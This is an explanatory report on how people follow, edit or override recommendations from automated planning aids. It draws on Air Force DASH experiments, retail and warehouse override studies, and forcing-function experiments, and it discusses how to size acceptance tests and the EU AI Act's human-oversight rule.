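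### Emergency managers imagine their future tools

In spring 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, ran three exercises on technology for emergency operations centers. They took place in Nashua, New Hampshire; Boulder, Colorado; and Seattle. Emergency managers took part alongside firefighters, police and staff from utilities, hospitals and other organizations.

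Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, describe how small groups identified problems in their work and then designed tools to solve them. Participants chose cards that described what a tool could do, what it would look like and how people would control it, then discussed how it might help or cause harm. The exercise produced 13 profiles of possible technologies, including a shared database for assessing risks and a tool that would sort planning data by importance.

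These exercises collected opinions and did not measure whether people relied on automated advice. Participants saw demonstrations of some technologies over lunch, but they were designing tools that did not yet exist, so they had no recommendations from those tools to follow or override. In a summary of the wider research program, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) likewise say the exercises were meant for brainstorming. The exercises also concerned mitigation, which means reducing risks in advance, rather than decisions during an emergency.

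The opinions are still useful because they show what might keep staff from using an advisor. Participants most often cited lack of skill with a tool as the reason for not adopting it. They expected staff to hesitate over a tool used only in emergencies and to prefer one they used in their daily work. They also worried that staff would rely too much on technology, lose their own judgment and be left without help if it failed. An opinion exercise can't show whether underuse or over-reliance would be the bigger problem in practice.

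### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested working advisors with military staff in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build tools for *battle managers*, who direct air operations as they unfold, and then test the tools in simulated missions. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost says that decisions took about one-seventh as long in the first round, in June 2025.

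Accounts of the second round, DASH-2, differ in emphasis. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes tools that matched weapons to identified targets, a narrower task than planning a whole mission, and calls their accuracy "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the wider program, told reporters that some of the machine-generated plans would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

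Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. He said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans, and he attributed the errors partly to the two-week limit for building the tools. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the official release. Both accounts could be correct, because software that makes errors can still be as accurate as people who also make them.

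Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the official account, one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible adjustment. If that rate applied to all 300, an operator would have to weed out about 90 invalid plans per problem. Generating plans faster helps only if a person or another program can find a good one in time.

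In the third round, held in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

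Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of operation involved, and one had only two years of training. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of new information, which they sometimes forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so its software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

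The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and the average of the human teams. The best human team might have scored well above 48%. A commander also needs only one viable plan, not a high percentage of them. If a team produced three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, there would be an 86% chance that at least one was viable, though someone would still have to identify which one.

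The simulation also could not fully include weather, which caused the error in Claude's example. Organizers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the best tool would have avoided that kind of mistake.

These figures can be used to estimate when overriding such a tool would help. Suppose an operator's replacement plans work 48% of the time. Under the earlier formula for team success, overriding a tool that is right 97% of the time helps only if she rejects its bad plans at more than 35 times the rate at which she rejects its good ones. For a tool that is right 70% of the time, the required ratio is only about 2.5. An experienced officer working on a familiar problem would probably write better replacement plans, which would lower both ratios.

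The published figures cover the speed, number and validity of the plans, not how often staff followed, edited or rejected them. The organizers did collect data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, and its final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. Frost told the *Dayton Daily News* that teams of people and machines will outperform either alone. The plan-validity figures from the third round don't test that claim, because they compare people with software, not with teams of the two. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, such teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

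Comments from participants suggest that editing was common. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. A valid plan can still need changes before anyone would want to use it. Nguyen also said she had begun as a skeptic but came to trust the tools as she used them, whereas the West Point cadets had only a description of how well the advisor had been tested.

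MASH, a later experiment in May 2026, linked three kinds of tool. One identified objects, another matched them with available weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was continuing but early trends showed a large gain in speed. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six assignments in the time that one had taken a week earlier. A week of practice may account for part of that gain. Linking the tools also creates a new problem for the operator, because if the software misidentifies an object, it can then produce a well-made plan for the wrong situation.

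ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another exercise, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. Frost said workload data supported the idea that air and space staff face similar decision problems. But lower workload would not show that the crew caught bad recommendations, and in Price and colleagues' simulation, the language-model assistant drew people's attention away from the map even when its suggestions were reasonable.

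### Overrides in warehouses

Warehouses and retailers use automated advisors at a scale that no experiment can match, and their staff make decisions with real consequences. Their tasks are usually smaller than planning a mission, but their records show what people do when they receive recommendations every day.

Warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba follow software instructions on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time. According to a presentation from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute, about three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer when workers changed the box.

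Sun and colleagues give two reasons for the departures. Workers sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases, the instructions were complex and workers were reluctant to follow them exactly. The algorithm mainly optimized the use of space in each box, but a tightly packed box can be hard to fill. As in the disaster-response game, the program did not account for part of the work needed to carry out its plan.

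The researchers then built an algorithm that took likely departures into account, and Alibaba tested it by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, workers using the old one switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that the new algorithm lowered that rate to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

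Fewer switches probably account for only part of that saving. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, reducing the rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would shorten the average by about 2.5%. The new instructions may also have been easier for workers who would have followed the old ones. The improvement came from changing the advice rather than pressing workers to obey it. Adapting the advice is a good remedy when workers depart from it because it is hard to carry out, but not if they are making a mistake that the algorithm would then learn to accommodate.

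### Overrides in retail

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why managers at the fashion retailer Zara departed from the clearance prices that software recommended, and by how much. They describe lack of trust as a major obstacle to such tools because it leads to *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are. In a clearance sale, that bias could mean keeping a price when the software recommends lowering it.

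In research covering seven sales campaigns at Zara, changes to the display made managers more likely to follow the recommended prices, although the calculation behind them stayed essentially the same. IESE Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports that giving managers revenue feedback they could interpret increased adherence most among those who had ignored the tool. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had already begun to consider the newly displayed measure on their own, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that their adherence rose only slightly.

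This agrees with the laboratory finding that an explanation helps most when it tells people something they don't already know. But as with advice matched to a dispatcher's priorities, higher adherence improves results only if the recommendations are better than what the managers would have chosen.

Planners sometimes depart from advice without deliberately rejecting it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a study of software that recommends when stores should reorder stock, found that managers often postponed recommended orders and placed orders when the software recommended none. They also changed the recommended quantities. A manager who postpones an order may be overriding the advice or just busy.

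In a study of hotel prices by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, managers found it hard to adjust prices because the software made so many recommendations, as the University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* explains. An analyst who saw many old prices left in place in a log could easily mistake the managers' lack of time for distrust. The laboratory prediction that busy people rely more on software assumes that following it takes less effort than doing nothing, but for the hotel managers, leaving the price alone was easiest.

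### Whether overriding paid

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied price overrides by staff at a large European online retailer in two field experiments covering about 700,000 products. Some overrides improved the company's results and others harmed them. The researchers could predict an override's quality, so the company could keep the useful ones and block many of the rest.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* examines forecasting at a large retailer. The managers made estimates rather than plans, but they faced a similar choice between the software's answer and their own. The study suggests that they improved forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain, and made them worse when they responded to pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. Experience with the business could help with scarce data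 or uncertainty, but it would not necessarily protect a manager from pressure or conflicting incentives.

An ordinary log of overrides can't show which kind a company has, because staff don't choose at random which advice to reject. Suppose a dispatcher receives 100 suggested routes. She follows the 80 for flights in calm weather, which arrive an average of 5 minutes late. She replaces the 20 for flights near storms, which arrive an average of 25 minutes late. The flights she rerouted were 20 minutes later than the others, which makes her overrides look harmful. But if the suggested routes would have led to average delays of 35 minutes, her overrides saved an average of 10 minutes per flight, and the log can't show this because nobody flew those routes.

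The bias can also make overrides look better than they are. A dispatcher who overrode the software only on easy flights would look skillful even if she added a few minutes to each. An analyst could compare flights in similar weather, but only using recorded conditions. If the dispatcher rejected a route because a pilot radioed her a storm warning, the warning may not be in the data. Overrides based on information the software lacks are therefore the hardest to evaluate, although they are the main reason for keeping a person involved.

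Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Alibaba could send similar orders to different algorithms and compare the results. An airline has less freedom to experiment, because it can't assign flights to routes it believes to be unsafe. Records from warehouses and shops therefore provide stronger evidence about overrides than those from most operations centers could, but the decisions they cover are simpler and get quicker feedback.

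### Military targeting

US forces have also used machine-learning tools in combat. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, on a tool used in a military operation that year. His claim that the tool saved many aircraft is a commander's judgment, and it doesn't establish how many the forces would have lost without the tool or how often personnel rejected its output.

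A rejection rate for a targeting system would also be hard to interpret. If officers rejected 2% of the targets that software recommended, the software might be right almost every time, or the officers might be approving targets with little review. To distinguish between these explanations, independent reviewers would have to examine both approved and rejected recommendations, using only what the officers could have known at the time. Even then, the results would be about target selection rather than planning.

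## Designing and testing a planning aid

A company that installs a planning program can rarely change how well the program plans, but it can decide when planners see a recommendation, what form it takes and what they must do before accepting it. None of these choices reliably helps. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which such changes led people to rely on the advice more appropriately, five in which reliance got worse and six with no explicit effect. A designer therefore has to weigh the evidence for each choice and then test the finished aid with the people who will use it.

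### When to show the advice

Planners who see the program's plan first may never work out one of their own. A designer can prevent this by asking planners for their plan before showing them the program's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared the two orders in experiments on judging guilt, a classification task.

In one experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating, while the other group did these steps in the opposite order.

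In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were accurate, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. This gap shows that the wrong advice reduced accuracy, but not that judging first protects people, because the first group had not yet seen the advice. After they saw it, only 43% chose the accurate rating, which is not clearly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first endorsed the wrong rating, but another 32 chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the AI and the evidence. Planners can seldom compromise between two routes in this way, so they might respond differently.

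A larger experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no benefit for final decisions. About 30% of each group were accurate in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

Even correct advice can fail to help if it comes after people have formed their own judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews often left people's opinions unchanged if they had already read the reviews. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had already given an answer. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. A dispatcher who is sure of a poor route may therefore keep it even when the program recommends a better one.

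Asking for a plan first also uses up the time the program was supposed to save. The program could instead ask only for the main decision, such as which side of the storm to pass, before showing a route. This would take less time and might prompt the comparison that some pilots skipped, but these experiments did not test it.

Agudo and colleagues propose a different division of labor, in which the person decides, the AI offers a second opinion to catch human errors, and another person or a committee examines any disagreement. A US airline already has a second person available, because the pilot in command shares responsibility for the plan. But the pilot would need time to examine each disagreement, and would soon run out of it if the program flagged every slightly slow route.

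### One plan, several plans or criticism

The designer also has to choose how many plans the program shows. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested this choice with ten military helicopter pilots averaging 2,486 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot directed three drones while ground units asked to borrow them. The pilot had to fit each request into the mission plan.

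The pilots worked without help, with an unranked set of workable plans from the program, or with the program's single best plan. They could change the single plan by choosing a different drone or a different place for the task in the schedule. Partway through each mission, the simulation stopped and the pilots marked where they thought the drones were.

| Measure | No help | Several plans | One plan |
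|---|---|---|---|
| Time to handle a request | 25.2 seconds | 17.9 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in recalling drone positions (no help = 100) | 100 | 97 | 125 |

Pilots given one plan reported the lowest workload but had the poorest idea of where their drones were. Roth and Schulte suggest that working out a solution fixes it in memory, so a pilot who only confirms one remembers less. That could matter when the situation changes and the pilot has to plan again. Pilots given several plans stayed aware of where their drones were but had a higher workload, partly because they kept switching among the plans.

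The paper is inconsistent about whether these differences are statistically significant, and with ten pilots they are best treated as trends. It also measured performance by speed, so it doesn't show which form led to better plans.

If a program does show several plans, they should differ in ways that matter. When a planner rejects a route, a near copy will probably have the same fault. Roth and Schulte designed a version that offered the best plan for each drone, but had no time to test it. The equivalent for a dispatcher would be the best route north of the storm and the best route south of it, instead of three northern routes.

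How a recommendation is displayed can matter as much as the number of plans. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), 32 people wearing headsets chose one of four targets in a two-story building, with recommendations from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They over-relied on the AI more when the headset drew the targets into their view of the building than when it showed them on a small map. The task was target selection, not planning, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more natural display will make people more critical.

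The program can instead leave the plan to the person and criticize it. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) argues for tools of this kind, which supply evidence for and against a person's own ideas, over tools that recommend an answer and defend it. The argument is conceptual, and Koon does not test it. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) tested a critiquing program with medical technologists who had to identify the antibodies in patients' blood. Those whose program criticized their reasoning as they worked made fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same software with the criticism switched off.

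Identifying an antibody is a diagnostic task with a right answer. A planning critic can check fuel and resources just as conclusively, but it has less basis for flagging a route that is merely longer than necessary. A critic also saves less work than a recommendation, because the planner still has to make the plan.

A critic also has the limitations of its underlying model. One built on the program in Layton and colleagues' Case 3 would have raised no warning about the poor eastern route and would have flagged the turbulence on the better western one. Planners might also take the absence of a warning as approval, which would be another form of automation bias.

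### Making planners check

Designers can also add steps, called *cognitive forcing functions*, that make people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

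With the forcing steps, participants had to click a button to see the advice, make a decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The table gives results for picking the ingredient.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
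| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The three forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. For the complete answer (ingredient and substitute), the reduction was too small to be statistically clear. The steps also did not differ clearly from one another.

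Overall accuracy did not improve, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets as a sign that the forcing steps also made people reject good advice. The averages in the table imply that the steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five points, from about 72% to 67%, when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with other advisors, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the advisor was right less than about 79% of the time. With an advisor that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly four points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if the few errors it prevented were dangerous.

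Participants found the system more complex when it included a forcing step. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it often, but neither difference was clear. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

More recent tests have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that, in decisions about managing diabetes, questions from the AI helped people follow right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. Asking people for their own feedback had little effect. But in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

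In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to planning. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third had to do both. A comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

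People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failure missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the group that clicked "Proceed". The paper's headline claim that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance therefore depends on a comparison with imagining a failure, which may have increased it.

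A further analysis, adjusted for differences among people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted figures in two ways. In the adjusted analysis, looking for assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate judgment compared with no prompt, and accuracy was higher on the tasks with errors. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted inaccurate judgments as accurate ones, in which case the assumption prompt did help. Until someone resolves this, the study only weakly supports adding either prompt.

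In interviews with 12 other participants, six preferred the assumption prompt, four preferred imagining a failure, and seven named the version without prompts as the least useful, which complicates the idea that users dislike being made to think. One of the few who objected said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". A dispatcher who sees the same question on twenty flights a day might object sooner than someone who sees it a few times in an hour.

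A designer can also make checking easier instead of making acceptance harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A routing aid might draw the storm's possible positions beside each leg, so that a dispatcher can see a narrow gap without opening another display.

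Requiring a reason is a common forcing step, but many programs require one only from planners who disagree. In the Fort Worth trial, "Accept" took one click while "Reject" opened a questionnaire. That makes following the advice easier than overriding it and adds to the penalty McLaughlin and Spiess describe for departing from a recommendation. Sometimes asking for a reason after an acceptance would reduce this imbalance and give the developers some idea of what planners check.

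### The right to edit

Letting planners change a recommendation can make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores with help from an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much.

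Higher acceptance doesn't guarantee better plans. Suppose experts score a program's plans at an average of 80 out of 100 and planners' own plans at 70. If planners accept half of the program's plans without being able to edit them, and use their own for the rest, the average is 75. Now suppose planners can edit the program's plans and accept 90% of them, but their edits lower the average score of those plans to 74. The overall average would fall slightly, to 73.6, even though acceptance rose by 40 percentage points.

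Planners' edits could just as easily improve a program's plan as make it worse, since planners often edit because they have information the program lacks. A designer can find out whether the edits help by saving each plan before and after the edit and having experts score both versions.

Limiting the size of edits, as in the forecasting experiment, works less well for plans. Moving one waypoint a few miles can put an aircraft in a storm, while moving the whole route to the other side of the storm may be harmless. It would be better for the program to accept any edit but immediately recalculate the fuel, timing and resources, and warn the planner if the plan no longer works. This check would still miss whatever the program's model leaves out.

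### Training on failures

Planners who have never seen the program fail may not know what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal to train radiologists on the ways AI commonly fails and to teach from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The article does not test this training.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants diagnose faults in a simulated process-control plant with an automated aid. Some participants encountered failures of the aid during training. They later checked more of the information behind its recommendations, but still did not always check enough. The task was fault diagnosis rather than planning, and more checking doesn't necessarily lead to better plans.

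Training that shows people an advisor's mistakes can put them off a good advisor. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people who have seen an AI advisor make a mistake may turn to a human advisor, even if the AI is usually better. A training session that shows only failures could therefore lead people who rely on the advisor too much to rely on it too little.

Trainers can reduce that risk by mixing failures with successes and explaining what sets them apart. A dispatcher who knows that the program ignores uncertainty in storm forecasts can tell when to look closely. If she knows only that it sometimes makes mistakes, she has a reason to doubt every route. To check whether the training worked, trainers could test dispatchers on good routes near storms, which they should accept, and on a kind of failure that the training did not cover. Trainers would also have to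 repeat the exercise when an update changes how the program fails.

### An acceptance test

After making these choices, the designer still does not know how the aid will affect planners. An acceptance test measures that effect before the aid goes into use. The test's central feature is a set of recommendations that the testers know to be bad.

The bad plans should come from failures the program has had or could plausibly have, such as an outdated storm position or a closed runway missing from its data. Experts who are not taking part in the test should confirm that each plan is bad and that a planner could discover the fault from the information available. If a planner couldn't discover it, following the plan would be reasonable. The test should be run in a simulator so that the bad plans can't affect real flights.

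Testers then score responses to right and wrong advice separately. Agudo and colleagues describe a real case in which nobody did this. Officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest severe over-reliance but don't establish it. The 3.2% covers all ratings and the 18% only the high-risk ones, so they don't show how the officials responded to the program's mistakes.

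Testers can also measure how far the advice changed people's choices without asking for a first plan. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that uses a comparison group without advice:

Influence = (share of unaided people who disagree with the advice − share of advised people who disagree) / share of unaided people who disagree

Suppose 60% of unaided dispatchers avoid a poor eastern route, but only 40% avoid it when the program recommends it. The influence is (60 − 40)/60, or one-third, meaning the recommendation led a third of the dispatchers who would otherwise have avoided the route to choose it. The influence is negative when advised people move away from the recommendation, but *Beyond AI advice* counts it as zero. An acceptance test should keep the negative value, because replacing it with zero makes the average influence look larger.

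Testers also need the unaided group to judge the results. They should compare three sets of plans for the same cases: those from planners with the program, those from planners alone and the program's own. Each planner can do half the cases with advice and half without, and other planners can do the reverse, so that nobody sees a case twice. Experts should score all the plans without knowing where they came from. They should judge an edited or replacement plan on its merits instead of assuming that every override of bad advice succeeded.

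The testers also need to decide in advance what counts as passing. A reasonable standard might require planners to do better with the aid than without it and to catch a stated share of the dangerous plans. If the testers also require planners using the aid to outperform the program alone, they should adjust the result for the program's real error rate, because the seeded errors make overriding the program look more valuable than it will be in real use.

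Frequent errors may also make planners more watchful than usual, so the test may overstate how many bad plans they would catch at work. A long run of good advice before the first bad plan would make the test more realistic. So would adding an occasional bad plan to routine simulator sessions over several months, though collecting enough cases would take longer.

### How many trials the test needs

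The wrong-advice trials determine the size of the test, because they are the scarcest. Suppose testers want to estimate the *override rate on wrong advice*, the share of bad plans that planners reject, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *n* is the number of wrong-advice trials, *p* is the override rate and *E* is the margin of error. Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they use 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. With *E* at 0.1, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96.

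If the advice is right 80% of the time, the test needs 480 trials to include 96 with wrong advice. That could mean giving 24 planners 20 plans each, four of them bad. The 384 trials with right advice would give the override rate for such advice to within about five percentage points. If the program were right 98% of the time, the test would need 4,800 trials to include as many errors, so testers usually have to add extra errors deliberately.

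The formula assumes that trials are independent, but four trials from the same planner are not, because a planner who accepts one bad plan is more likely than others to accept the next. In the extreme case, each planner would either accept all four bad plans or reject all four. The 24 planners would then provide only 24 independent observations, and the margin of error would be 20 points instead of 10.

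Most groups fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the similarity of one person's responses with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than responses from different people and 1 if they are identical. The required number of trials grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of wrong-advice trials per planner. If *m* is 4 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, and the test needs about 154 wrong-advice trials instead of 96. The table shows how many planners that requires when a fifth of the plans are bad.

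| ρ | Planners needed, 20 plans each | Planners needed, 40 plans each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 54 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |

Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more people. When ρ is 0.2, doubling the number of plans per person reduces the number of planners from 39 to 29 but raises the total number of plans from 780 to 1,160. Few airlines could spare even 29 dispatchers for a test, so many will have to accept a wider margin. A pilot study can roughly estimate ρ. The final analysis must account for repeated responses from the same person, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did by grouping its 206 disagreements by participant.

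A test needs an adequate sample of bad plans as well as of people. If every dispatcher sees the same four bad routes, the test shows only how dispatchers respond to those four, however many dispatchers take part. Testers should write a larger set of bad plans and give each planner a different selection.

Comparing two designs takes even more trials. Suppose planners reject 50% of bad plans with the current design, and the designer hopes a forcing step will raise that to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the designer needs roughly 90 wrong-advice trials with each design, even if all the trials are independent. If the true improvement is 10 points, the designer needs about 385 with each. Most of the planning experiments described earlier were far too small to detect a 10-point improvement.

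### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) will apply to some planning aids, those the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias" and mentions particularly in connection with systems that recommend decisions to people.

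The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities for dispatching them, and systems for emergency patient triage. A program that recommends which fire engines to send would therefore normally count as high-risk. A program that suggests routes to airline dispatchers is not on the list, and the EU regulates aviation safety largely through separate legislation.

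An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as some that only improve the result of work a person has already completed. The developer of a critic that reviews a dispatcher's finished plan might try to use this exception, but that would be hard to justify if the criticism could change which patient gets the first ambulance.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover the Air Force tools described earlier, even if a European force adopted them. If a civilian rescue service also used a military planning program, the program would no longer be exclusively military, and the Act could apply to the rescue service's use.

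Article 14 sets no minimum override rate and doesn't require an experiment with planners. A developer might try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias and an override button, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. An acceptance test would be better evidence that people can oversee the system in practice.

Developers have more time to test a planning aid before the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III. The rules were due to apply to those uses from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.
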